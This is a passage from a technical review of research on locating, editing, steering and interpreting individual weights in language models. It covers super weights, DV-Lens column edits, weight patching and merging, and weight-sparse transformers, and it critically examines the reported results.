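| None | 0 | 60.65% | 73.3% |
| Largest | 100 | 25.30% | 26.3% |
| Largest | 4,096 | 26.30% | 26.1% |
| Largest | 8,192 | about 25% | about 25% |
| Largest and their neighbours | about 36,900 | 25.59% | 26.1% |
| Random, in down projections | 4,096 | 64.18% | not tested |
| LoRA on down projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% | not tested |

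Training the largest weights destroyed the models' ability to answer, while training the same number of random weights improved on the original OLMo-1B. Adding neighbouring weights made no difference, which is unsurprising because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so adjacent weights in a matrix have no special relationship.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights are important but can't be trained in isolation. Their experiment supports a narrower claim about large weights. Only two weights in OLMo-1B are known super weights, and only 58 positions ever produced the largest spikes in their own tests, so most of the 100 to 8,192 trained weights can't have been shown to be super weights. (The limitations section of the paper states that the training used positions found from spikes, which contradicts the methods section and is hard to square with these numbers.)

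The random control also isn't well matched, because it uses only down projections, whereas 48 of the 100 largest weights are in other matrices. The result comes from a single run on one model. Training large weights other than the two super weights, or random weights matched by matrix and input size, would show what causes the collapse.

The size of the training steps is a plausible cause. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, moves each weight by a similar amount per step even if their gradients differ greatly. In the two-weight model, adding 0.1 to $a$ changes the output by 0.01, and adding 0.1 to $b$ changes it by 0.4. A step size that is harmless for $a$ can therefore be far too large for $b$. In language models, large weights often receive unusually large inputs, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the resulting large gradients destabilise training.

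If overshooting caused the collapse, a smaller learning rate might prevent it, but the experiments used the same rate throughout. Overshooting doesn't fully explain the collapse, because the loss on the training questions fell while the perplexity on held-out data exploded. Importance and trainability don't always conflict. Qi and colleagues got good results by training only the top 1% of weights on their safety map, which uses a score that, unlike magnitude, depends on the behaviour being trained.

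The comparison with ordinary LoRA, applied to the attention matrices, is less clear than Subramanian and colleagues suggest. They report that LoRA scored 66.88% on OLMo-1B, above the 64.18% for random weights. But when they repeated LoRA with ten random seeds, it averaged 62.90% (standard deviation 0.45 points). On OLMo-7B, they first report 77.3% for LoRA, but the ten-seed average was 66.05%, below the untrained model's 73.3%. The paper doesn't explain these differences, so it is unclear whether LoRA did better than training random weights.

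They also tested whether LoRA needs to adjust anything connected to the super weights. The large weights are mostly in the down projections, which LoRA left untouched here, so they froze the LoRA updates to the attention matrices at the same row and column numbers. Rows with the same number in the down projection and the attention output matrix are related, since both write to the same coordinate of the residual stream. But each column of the down projection belongs to a feed-forward neuron, which is unrelated to the column with the same number in an attention matrix. The rows of the query, key and value matrices don't correspond to those of the down projection either.

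Freezing these positions had no effect on average accuracy. The restricted and unrestricted models gave identical predictions for all ten seeds in OLMo-7B and for eight in OLMo-1B. Freezing 6.8% of the trained parameters in OLMo-1B would normally change at least a few of the 2,376 answers, so it is worth checking whether the restriction took effect. A more relevant experiment would apply LoRA to the down projections and hold only the known super weights at their original values.

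## Can behaviour be steered by adjusting selected weights?

Steering has to stay adjustable, unlike an edit that makes a model place the Space Needle in Rome. The tutoring company that wants a model to list who is sharing before it does a division might want full lists for young children, a short reminder for older pupils and no list for teachers.

### Scaling a weight change

A developer can build such a control from weights or from activations. Activation steering adds a vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations during a run. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe both approaches with one formula:

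$$h = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,x + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Here $x$ is the input to a weight matrix $W$, $h$ is the output, $b$ is a constant vector called the bias, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the strengths. A steering vector changes only the bias, so it adds the same amount for every input, whereas a weight change adds $m_1\,\Delta W\,x$, which depends on the input. If $\Delta W$ responds mainly to text about dividing things up, the change will be large in a sharing problem and close to zero in a poem. Changing weights could therefore be more selective than adding a vector.

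*Steer2Edit* (2026) uses this dependence to turn a steering vector into weight edits, without any training. Each component $i$ gets an edit of the form

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\, u_i k_i^\top$$

where $u_i$ is the direction that the edit adds to the output, $k_i$ determines which inputs trigger it, and $\lambda_i$ is its strength. Since the method divides a limited total strength among the components, the values of $\lambda_i$ form a kind of map. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) works in the opposite direction and derives conditions under which activation steering can reproduce a weight update, to first order.

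In practice, the two approaches behave much alike when a developer turns up the strength. Xu and colleagues compared steering vectors, LoRA and fine-tuning of a down projection, in one layer each of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The target behaviours included power-seeking and psychopathic answers. For every prompt they had two matched answers, $A_p$ with the target trait and $A_n$ without it, and they calculated two quantities:

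$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_p)+P(A_n)}{1-P(A_p)-P(A_n)}$$

Suppose the two answers start with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and strong steering lowers these to 0.003 and 0.0001. Preference rises from 1.1 to 3.4 because the first answer is now 30 times as likely as the second, but utility falls from −3.2 to −5.8 because the model has become less likely to give either answer.

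For all three kinds of intervention, preference rose almost linearly at small strengths and then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength and fell in either direction. So a weight change can adjust behaviour gradually, but these curves don't show that it avoids the side effects of a steering vector. The utility measure is also rather strict, since it would fall if the model switched to an equally good answer in different words.

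None of these weight changes used an importance map to choose which weights to adjust.

### From a column of weights to tokens

In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to work out which tokens a small group of weights makes more or less likely. Each group is one column of a weight matrix. In the down projection, a column contains one neuron's outgoing weights. In the query, key and value matrices, it contains the weights that read one coordinate of the residual stream.

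The calculation follows the effect of a column $w$ through the rest of the model:

1. Raising the activation that multiplies the column by a small amount $\epsilon$ changes the matrix's output by $\epsilon w$.
2. The later layers turn this into a change of about $\epsilon J w$ in the model's final vector. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how fast each number in the final vector changes with each number in the matrix's output.
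3. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into logits, which are the scores that determine the token probabilities.

The Jacobian differs between prompts, so Cui and colleagues average it over a fixed set of them. The result is a signed number for every token in the vocabulary:

$$r = W_U\,\bar{J}\,w$$

Skipping the second step can be misleading. Suppose $w = (1, 0)$, and suppose the first coordinate of the final vector raises the token "field" and the second raises "complete". Multiplying $w$ directly by $W_U$ suggests that the column promotes "field" and has no effect on "complete". But if the later layers turn $(1, 0)$ into $(0.2, -0.5)$, the column mainly suppresses "complete".

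Some columns have readable effects. For example, one column in a query matrix of Mistral-7B promotes variants of "field" and suppresses variants of "complete". Others affect an assortment of word fragments with no obvious theme. The effects also reverse when the activation changes sign, so a column that promotes "field" on one input can suppress it on another.

To check the predictions, Cui and colleagues made small changes along 720 column directions in nine models and measured the logits. The predicted direction of change was right for 98.0% of tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. The method was much less accurate at identifying the tokens that changed most. Of the 64 tokens with the most extreme predictions (32 up and 32 down), 40.7% were among the 64 that actually changed most in the same direction. This overlap rose from 21.4% in the earliest layers tested to 67.2% in the latest.

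The 98.0% result is stronger if the predictions came from the average Jacobian, because it would then show that one interpretation of a column holds for different prompts. Cui and colleagues describe the test using the formula for a single prompt. If they used that prompt's own Jacobian, they were comparing a derivative with a small step in the same direction, and the signs should nearly always agree.

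A token's probability doesn't necessarily rise when its logit does. If the logit for "Rome" rises by 0.1 and the logit for "Seattle" rises by 0.3, "Rome" becomes less likely relative to "Seattle".

### Changing the answer by editing columns

The same calculation, run backwards, gives a direction for editing. For a concept such as France, Cui and colleagues start from its tokens and use the averaged Jacobian to find the unit vector $\hat{d}$ that most favours them in a given matrix's output. They then edit selected columns in one of two ways:

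$$w' = w - \alpha\,\hat{d}\,(\hat{d}^\top w) \quad \text{(ablation)}, \qquad w' = w + \alpha\,\lVert w \rVert\,\hat{d} \quad \text{(steering)}$$

If $w = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{d} = (1, 0)$, ablation with $\alpha = 1$ gives $(0, 4)$ and steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $(5.5, 4)$. Swapping ablates one concept and steers towards another.

Cui and colleagues tried these edits on ten facts in 21 models, changing between 0.05% and 5% of the columns. Ablation succeeded if the original answer disappeared from the model's 16-token continuation, and steering succeeded if the new answer appeared. They counted only the 66 of 210 cases in which the intact model's continuation contained the right answer. They also applied a looser measure to all 210 cases, under which an edit succeeded if any token of the answer became more or less likely, as intended, at any of several positions. The table gives the best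 result for each edit when applied to attention and feed-forward matrices together.

| Edit | Continuation changed as intended | Some token probability moved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 61 of 66 | 209 of 210 |
| Steering | 28 of 66 | 210 of 210 |
| Swapping | 23 of 66 | 198 of 210 |

Steering moved a token probability in the right direction every time, but it produced the new answer in fewer than half of the eligible cases. The first measure is very easy to pass by chance. If five independent checks each had a 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time.

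Even under the stricter measure, some edits that achieved little count as successes. Qwen2.5-3B originally placed the Grand Mosque of Paris in "the 10th arrondissement of Paris, France". After an ablation, it wrote only "the 10th arrondissement", which counts as a success because the country is missing. Other edits did what a developer would want. For example, after steering, the same model wrote that limoncello came from the south of France instead of the south of Italy, but still correctly described it as a yellow liqueur made from lemon zest.

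The edits weren't always small. Cui and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from values between 0.25 and 8, separately for each model and type of edit. At $\alpha = 8$, an ablation reverses the concept's component in a column and makes it seven times as large, rather than removing it. Steering adds a vector eight times as long as the column.

Steering worked best when only 0.1% to 0.2% of the columns were edited. Editing more columns at the same strength made the push stronger but didn't produce the new answer more often. However, the strength was chosen for the 0.2% setting, which would favour results near it.

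Across all settings, the selected edits succeeded 30.8% of the time on average, compared with 3.1% for random edits of the same size. However, the random edits used both different columns and a random direction, so the comparison doesn't show whether selecting the columns helped.

There is reason to suspect that the direction does much of the work. Each selected column in a matrix gets a multiple of the same vector $\hat{d}$. If $f_i$ is the activation that multiplies column $i$, the matrix's output changes by

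$$\Delta h = \Big(\sum_{i \in S} \alpha\,\lVert w_i \rVert\, f_i\Big)\,\hat{d}$$

where $S$ is the set of selected columns. This is activation steering along $\hat{d}$, with a strength that depends on the input. Choosing other columns would change when and how strongly the edit acts, but not the direction it pushes in. Adding the same $\hat{d}$ to random columns would show how much the selection contributes.

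### From a token to a whole answer

Pushing a model towards one token can affect everything it writes afterwards, because each new token depends on the text so far. After a swap, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked in music and was "a renowned composer and pianist". The edit may have directly affected only the word "music", since "composer" and "pianist" follow naturally from it.

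This works for a fact that depends on a single word. It is less clear how it would help the tutoring company, since a list of who is sharing could begin with "Greg", "There are" or "First", and the model would still have to name everyone. Cui and colleagues didn't test such behaviours or measure whether the edits damaged performance on unrelated tasks, so their results don't yet show that adjusting the selected columns is a practical way to steer behaviour.

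Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, found that activation steering has the opposite weakness. They steered language style, personality and sentiment at three levels of detail. A broad target might be enthusiasm, a narrower one the use of celebratory emphasis, and the most specific one the word "hooray". The scores below combine expression of the target, instruction following and fluency on a scale from 0 to 4. They are averages over the three domains for Gemma-2-9B, calculated from the detailed results. (The averages quoted in the paper's text are slightly lower for activation steering.)

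| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Difference of mean activations | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

Activation steering matched prompting on broad aims but did far worse when the output had to contain particular words. The simpler vector, the difference between average activations with and without the target, was practically useless for this second task. DV-Lens edits are designed for particular words, so they may be useful where these vectors fail. But users can request the word directly in a prompt, which is a hard baseline for any such edit to beat.

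### Transplanting parts of an instruction-tuned model

A model has to follow instructions throughout its answer. *Weight Patching* tests which parts of an instruction-tuned model restore this behaviour when copied into the base model. The main experiments use three pairs of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters.

The unit is an attention head or a neuron. For a neuron, the researchers copy all its incoming and outgoing weights. For a head, they copy only its query and output weights, because several heads can share the same key and value weights.

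Judging every transplant by the finished text would be slow and unreliable, so they use an internal measure. They run the tuned model on the same requests with and without an instruction, such as "write in capitals", and average the difference in its activations. The resulting vector $v$ represents the instruction at one layer. A component's score is the share of the gap between the two models that its transplant closes:

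$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_{\text{patched}}, v) - \mathrm{sim}(z_{\text{base}}, v)}{\mathrm{sim}(z_{\text{tuned}}, v) - \mathrm{sim}(z_{\text{base}}, v)}$$

where $z$ is the activation at that layer and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures its similarity to $v$. If the similarities are 0.2 for the base model, 0.7 for the tuned model and 0.25 for the patched one, the transplant scores 0.1.

The highest-scoring components were mostly neurons in early layers. Copying *activations* from the tuned model pointed instead to attention heads in the middle layers. On the task of writing in capitals, removing those heads from the tuned model badly damaged performance, but copying their weights into the base model restored little. The heads seem to pass on information from earlier neurons. The early neurons did better on both tests, so they are more likely to be where tuning stored the behaviour.

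Copying the top 5% of components restored a substantial part of instruction following in all three model sizes, and it restored more than copying the 5% selected from activations. This is evidence of sufficiency, which pruning experiments can't provide. In the 3-billion-parameter model, though, that 5% comes to more than 100 million weights, whereas removing about 1,500 weights made a similar model collapse.

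The results also didn't reveal a single set of weights for following instructions. Copying the 2,000 top early neurons for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction and less with the others. The study covers only six types of instruction from the IFEval benchmark, because the measure wasn't reliable for the rest.

The transplants were all-or-nothing, so they don't show whether a developer could scale the behaviour smoothly. Removing early neurons had little effect until enough were gone, and then performance collapsed, so scaling them would be a poor way to adjust the behaviour gradually. The effects of later neurons, which help turn the instruction into words, added up more evenly, so scaling those might work better.

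Mapping every neuron by exact transplants took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest. A first-order estimate took 6 seconds for the smallest and 28 seconds for the largest. The top 1,000 neurons from the two methods overlapped by about 80% for the smallest model, but only 49% for the largest. The estimate is therefore useful for shortlisting neurons, but a developer would still need to test them.

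### Adding the difference between two models

Weight arithmetic skips the map altogether. The developer fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, subtracts one set of weights from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference to the original model:

$$\theta' = \theta + k\,(\theta_{+} - \theta_{-})$$

For the tutoring company, $\theta_{+}$ would be a copy of the model trained to list everyone who is sharing, and $\theta_{-}$ would be a copy trained to give only the number. Setting $k$ to zero restores the original model, and a negative value makes the answers shorter.

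Using two copies removes some of what fine-tuning teaches by accident. Suppose both training sets consist of primary-school mathematics, which moves a weight by $+0.01$. Learning to list people moves it another $+0.02$, and learning to be terse moves it $-0.02$. The total changes are $+0.03$ and $-0.01$. Subtracting them cancels the effect of the mathematics and leaves $0.04$, which reflects only the behaviour. The cancellation is imperfect if the two copies learn the shared material to different degrees.

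The method can alter every weight that training changed, so any selectivity comes from the training data. A parameter importance map could limit the change to the components that produce the behaviour.

*Weight Patching* tests a related idea in model merging, which combines several fine-tuned experts into one model. Task arithmetic, a simple merging method, adds each expert's difference from the base model without using a map. The paper instead weights each expert's change at each head and neuron in proportion to the expert's score there. If an instruction expert scores 0.3 on a neuron and a mathematics expert scores 0.1, the merged neuron gets 75% of the first expert's change and 25% of the second's.

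The table compares this with task arithmetic and WIDEN, an earlier merging method, using experts made from Llama-2-13B. The last three columns are averages of the reported scores on tests of programming, general knowledge and mathematics.

| Experts merged | IFEval, task arithmetic | IFEval, WIDEN | IFEval, mapped | Other five, task arithmetic | Other five, WIDEN | Other five, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
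| Code, instruction | 31.6 | 30.4 | 54.0 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 34.5 |
| Code, mathematics | 21.9 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 34.9 |
| Instruction, mathematics | 31.3 | 30.8 | 37.9 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.6 |
| All three | 32.9 | 31.4 | 42.1 | 28.8 | 38.1 | 36.9 |

The mapped merge had the best average over all six tests in three of the four combinations, but that lead comes entirely from IFEval. On the other five tests, WIDEN did better in every combination except code and instruction, where another merging method, DARE TIES, slightly beat the mapped merge. The researchers also used IFEval to study instruction following. If the same prompts produced the importance scores used for merging, the map may be partly fitted to the test.

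Preserving the instruction expert's skills cannot explain all of the IFEval gain, because that expert scored only 35.5 by itself. Even a plain average of the code and instruction experts scored 40.3.

Adding experts' full weight changes to a base model can have serious side effects. When task arithmetic combined the instruction and mathematics experts, the merged model solved 4.3% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 18.9% for the base model. A plain average of the same two experts solved 20.7%. Averaging halves each expert's change, so the combined change in task arithmetic may have been too large. If so, scaling it down would help even without an importance map.

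These merging results don't compare weight arithmetic with activation steering. *Why Steering Works* makes the closest comparison and reports similar trade-offs for scaled weight changes and steering vectors, but each weight change came from a single fine-tuning run. The cross-language tests by Yang and colleagues also give no clear evidence that weight changes generalise better than activation steering.

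### What would a map have to add?

Map-based control has to compete with methods that need no map. In tests by Yang and colleagues, LoRA did slightly better than a good prompt, but its output was less relevant. On the larger Gemma model they tested, an activation method called A-PSR, which adjusts its strength at each token, raised expression of the target by 1.30 points on a 0-to-2 scale, but other measures worsened by 0.12 on average after rescaling. Side effects generally grew with the strength of steering. A fair comparison must therefore measure side effects at settings where the methods produce the behaviour equally strongly.

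Side effects are also hard to predict from how similar two behaviours look inside the model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Sometimes strengthening one behaviour also strengthened a second, but strengthening the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. If weight edits behave the same way, a developer can't assume that an edit to one behaviour won't affect another just because their maps differ.

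To isolate the value of a map, a developer could apply the weight difference for listing people only to the highest-scoring components, and adjust $k$ until the lists are as common as with the full difference. As a control, they could apply the same difference to random components matched by layer and type. The map would be worth making if the mapped version did less harm to other tasks than the random version, the full difference and a good prompt.

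One practical advantage of a weight edit over a prompt is that it stays in the model without taking up space in every request. But the edit can remain after its effect has faded. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined steering directions written into a model's weights and found that later fine-tuning could weaken the steered behaviour. Across 20 runs, the fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, and 0.09% on average, so the behaviour must have changed through other pathways. A developer who checked only the edited weights would find them almost intact and could wrongly conclude that the steering still worked.

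## Can the role of a single weight be explained?

An edit to a selected weight is easier to trust if the developer knows what the weight does. In the made-up map of the sharing mistake, weight B mattered for the mistake and hardly at all for ordinary requests, but the developer can't tell from its score whether it helps the model count people or does something else. They need a description of B's role that also holds on new text. Superposition, redundancy and the choice of basis make such a description hard to find.

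### Why single weights resist explanation

Superposition means that a model stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions. A feature is a property of the text that the model keeps track of, such as a mention of siblings. Suppose an activation of only two numbers stores three features, as directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Activation |
|---|---|
| Siblings | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Money | (1, 0) |
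| Dates | (−0.5, −0.87) |

A neuron weights the two components of this activation by −0.5 and 0.87 and outputs their sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The sum is 1 for siblings and −0.5 for both money and dates, so the neuron responds only to siblings. Deleting the weight of 0.87 lowers the response to siblings from 1 to 0.25 and raises the response to dates from 0 to 0.25. The weight was therefore promoting siblings and suppressing dates, even though the neuron as a whole has a single clear meaning.

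It is uncertain how much superposition occurs in real models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) call it a hypothesised cause of the difficulty. Under this hypothesis, a dense model (one with nearly all weights nonzero) approximates a much larger network with far fewer connections per neuron.

Redundancy hides a weight's role behind a backup. Take a model that computes

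$$y = \min(1,\, a + b), \qquad a = b = 1$$

Deleting either weight alone leaves the output at 1, and deleting both reduces it to 0. Deleting the weights one at a time therefore gives each a score of zero. Gradient scores are also zero, because the output stops changing once $a + b$ exceeds 1. In the intact model, $a$ doesn't matter on any input, so a description of when it matters would be empty.

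The choice of basis is a problem even without superposition or backups. An attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix $W_V$ and later by an output matrix $W_O$, with only a weighted average over tokens in between. As with the two matrices of a LoRA update, anyone can insert an invertible matrix $M$ and its inverse between them:

$$W_V W_O = (W_V M)(M^{-1} W_O)$$

The head still computes the same function, but its individual weights can be completely different.

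For example, suppose a head takes one number as input and has two internal channels, with value weights (2, 0) and output weights (1, 0), so it doubles its input. The table shows what happens to the value weights and their scores when the input is 1 and $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the head's output.

| Version of the head | Value weights | Gradients | Weight times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
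| Original | 2, 0 | $g$, 0 | $2g$, 0 |
| First channel rescaled by 10 | 20, 0 | $0.1g$, 0 | $2g$, 0 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1.41, 1.41 | $0.71g$, $0.71g$ | $g$, $g$ |

All three versions double the input. Rescaling changes a weight's magnitude and gradient but not their product. Datta and colleagues proved that this product is the slope of the loss with respect to $\log|w|$, and multiplying a weight by 10 only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the slope stays the same. Rotation mixes the channels, which splits the product between two weights. A map would therefore show one important value weight in the original head and two in the rotated head, although the heads behave identically.

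The effect is large enough to exploit in real models. *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rotates a model's matrices to concentrate the importance scores on fewer weights before pruning it. When SparseGPT deleted two of every four weights in LLaMA3-70B, perplexity rose by 3.4 points with the rotation and by 8.1 points without it.

Neurons are less arbitrary than the channels inside a head, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) explains that a rotation applied before this function can be undone after it only if the function is unaffected by rotation, and that the usual functions are affected. But a neuron's incoming weights still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, which can be rotated freely.

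### Training a model with few nonzero weights

Forcing most weights to be zero should reduce all of these problems. A neuron with only a few connections is less able to mix features, and a tight limit on connections makes backups less likely. The limit also rules out most rotations, since a rotation usually turns zeros into other numbers, as in the last row of the table.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later training step made it large enough.

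They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the smallest set of parts that can do the task alone. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. They pruned as many neurons and channels as they could, by freezing each at its average activation, while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. At that loss, the model gives the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

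The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine weights between them, few enough for a person to check each weight. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. When the string has to end, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

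Another circuit explains a failure. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. If the average is high enough, it treats the list as nested. This implies that a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model wrongly closes it with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues tested the unpruned model on long lists, and it made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is much closer to a diagnosis than anything in the pruning experiments, because the explanation predicted which new inputs would fail.

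Sparse training doesn't remove superposition or redundancy entirely. The two neurons and two attention channels in the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Only some nodes have the same meaning on all the training text. In the bracket circuit, two successive attention layers write almost the same signal to the same channel. Deleting the later layer's contribution raised the loss by 0.004, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the earlier layer's contribution raised it by only 0.0007. Someone who tested only deletion could have concluded that the later layer was contributing a different signal.

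### A readable circuit can still be wrong

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on models trained on short, simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits for two language tasks, with a weaker result for a third. But the pruning procedure also found a circuit for a nonsense task that had no reason to have been learned, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she".

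Other circuits worked differently from the model they came from. In one, an attention head that attended to the name in the original model instead spread its attention evenly after pruning and used channels that responded only to names. Drori also pruned a model 100 times on sentences that mention a man and a woman, where the pronoun should match the first name. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely on sentences with two men or two women, which the original model got right 81% of the time. They had apparently learned to avoid the pronoun that matches the second name.

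A reply to Drori's post suggests that the pruning procedure can delete parts whose effects happen to cancel in a way that gives the right answer. Drori deleted nodes by setting them to zero, which usually gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits than freezing them at their average. The criticism therefore applies less directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues checked by hand. Drori also blames the pruning procedure rather than sparse training. The criticism is still a good reason to test an explanation on the unpruned model, as with the long lists.

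### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser also worsens its predictions. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved the predictions and the circuits. However, Gao and colleagues couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists that limit and the extra computation as unsolved.

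*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains larger models in the same style, with about 416 million weights, to predict steps in formal proofs. Even the sparsest keeps 10% of its weights, about 42 million, so its neurons have far more connections than those of a model that keeps one weight in 1,000.

A developer who wants to debug an existing dense model could train a sparse one alongside it. Gao and colleagues did this and linked the two models with *bridges*, learned maps that translate activations between them at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that represents the type of quotation mark, then translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on colons in Python code, had a weaker effect. Both tests changed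 activations, so they don't show what any weight in the dense model does.

### Writing a rule for one weight

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), ask whether a short rule can predict when a weight matters across all the text a model was trained on. Their method has three steps:

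1. Run the model with and without the weight, and measure the KL divergence between the two predictions at every token. KL divergence is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Keep the positions that account for 90% of the total.
2. Show a language model these positions, with eight tokens of context on either side. It writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the token is `import` or `from`".
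3. Score each rule by deleting the weight in some places and keeping it in others.

The score compares four losses. $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, and $L_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight deleted everywhere. $L_f$ is the loss if the weight remains only where the rule holds, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss if it remains only where the rule doesn't hold. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_f}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = \frac{L_\varnothing - L_{\neg f}}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

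Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Keeping the weight only where the rule holds gives a loss of 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Keeping it only where the rule doesn't hold gives 2.008, so the inverse is 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse, which here is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

A rule that always holds would score perfectly, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any rule that holds at more than half of all positions. A random rule that holds at half of them would score about 0.5, well below the required score.

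They sampled nonzero weights from the feed-forward parts of four models. One is a sparse code model by Gao and colleagues, with about 99% of its weights at zero. Two are Drori's story models, which share an architecture, though one is about 98% sparse and the other is dense. The fourth, Pythia-70m, is a small dense model trained on varied text. The table shows the percentage of weights that passed, with standard errors. To pass in the last column, a weight's average score over ten new samples of text had to exceed the threshold and be reliably above that of an uninterpretable weight.

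| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples ("robust") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, sparse | 37.3 ± 3.9 | 35.3 ± 3.9 | 15.0 ± 1.7 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 ± 1.5 | 17.2 ± 1.4 | 9.6 ± 1.1 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 ± 1.4 | 9.0 ± 1.2 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 5.0 ± 0.6 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |

Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training text, provide the most informative comparison. The robust rate was about six times as high in the sparse model. Testing the rules on new text is important because 12% of the weights in Pythia-70m seemed interpretable on the text used to write the rules, but almost none were on ten new samples.

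Individual weights in a dense model usually have smaller effects than those in a sparse model, so their scores contain more noise. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models still scored higher when they compared weights with effects of similar size. However, none of the weights they sampled from Pythia-70m were in the high-impact range, where deleting a weight changes the loss by at least 0.0001.

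### Which percentage to believe

The paper's abstract gives the share of interpretable weights as 12 to 31%, which doesn't match any column of the table. An abstract for a conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the figures for one new sample, which are 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The paper's introduction gives 20 to 30%, but only for high-impact weights in the sparse models. The 12 to 31% may come from an earlier version of the analysis.

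The robust rates, 15.0% and 9.6%, are the safest to quote because they depend least on which text the researchers sampled. The stricter test may not explain all of the fall from 35.3% to 15.0% in the Gao model. If the errors are ordinary standard errors of a proportion, the first figure comes from about 150 weights and the second from about 440, so the two sets of weights must have differed.

These rates exclude weights that are exactly zero. The paper says that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but this includes the zeros, which do nothing. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the rest are interpretable, 99.15% of all its weights count as explained, but the nonzero weights contribute only 0.15 percentage points of that total.

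The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with other language models changed them by up to about 30 points, with stronger models doing better, though the order of the four models stayed the same. A weight that fails the test may therefore have a role that a stronger model could describe.

Whether a weight's role can be explained also depends on what the rules can express. One weight helps stop the model from closing a string too early. The best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that could check the preceding eight tokens scored 0.83. But Python functions of this kind still can't express whether a phrase refers to a person. If weight B in the sharing example mattered whenever the finder was one of the people sharing, this method would probably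 classify it as uninterpretable.

### When a weight matters and what it does

The rules can show detail that a description of a neuron's activations might miss. For example, one neuron in the Gao model responds to numbers, and the rules for several of its nine nonzero incoming weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits.

A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". Of the 20 incoming weights with the strongest effects, six matter on these verbs. Three matter on verbs of thought such as "believed", where they lower the neuron's activation, and seven matter at commas and full stops. Some of these labels are tentative. For example, the rule for a weight that matters on "would" and "could" had a recovery of only 0.27, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim grouped that weight partly by its resemblance to others.

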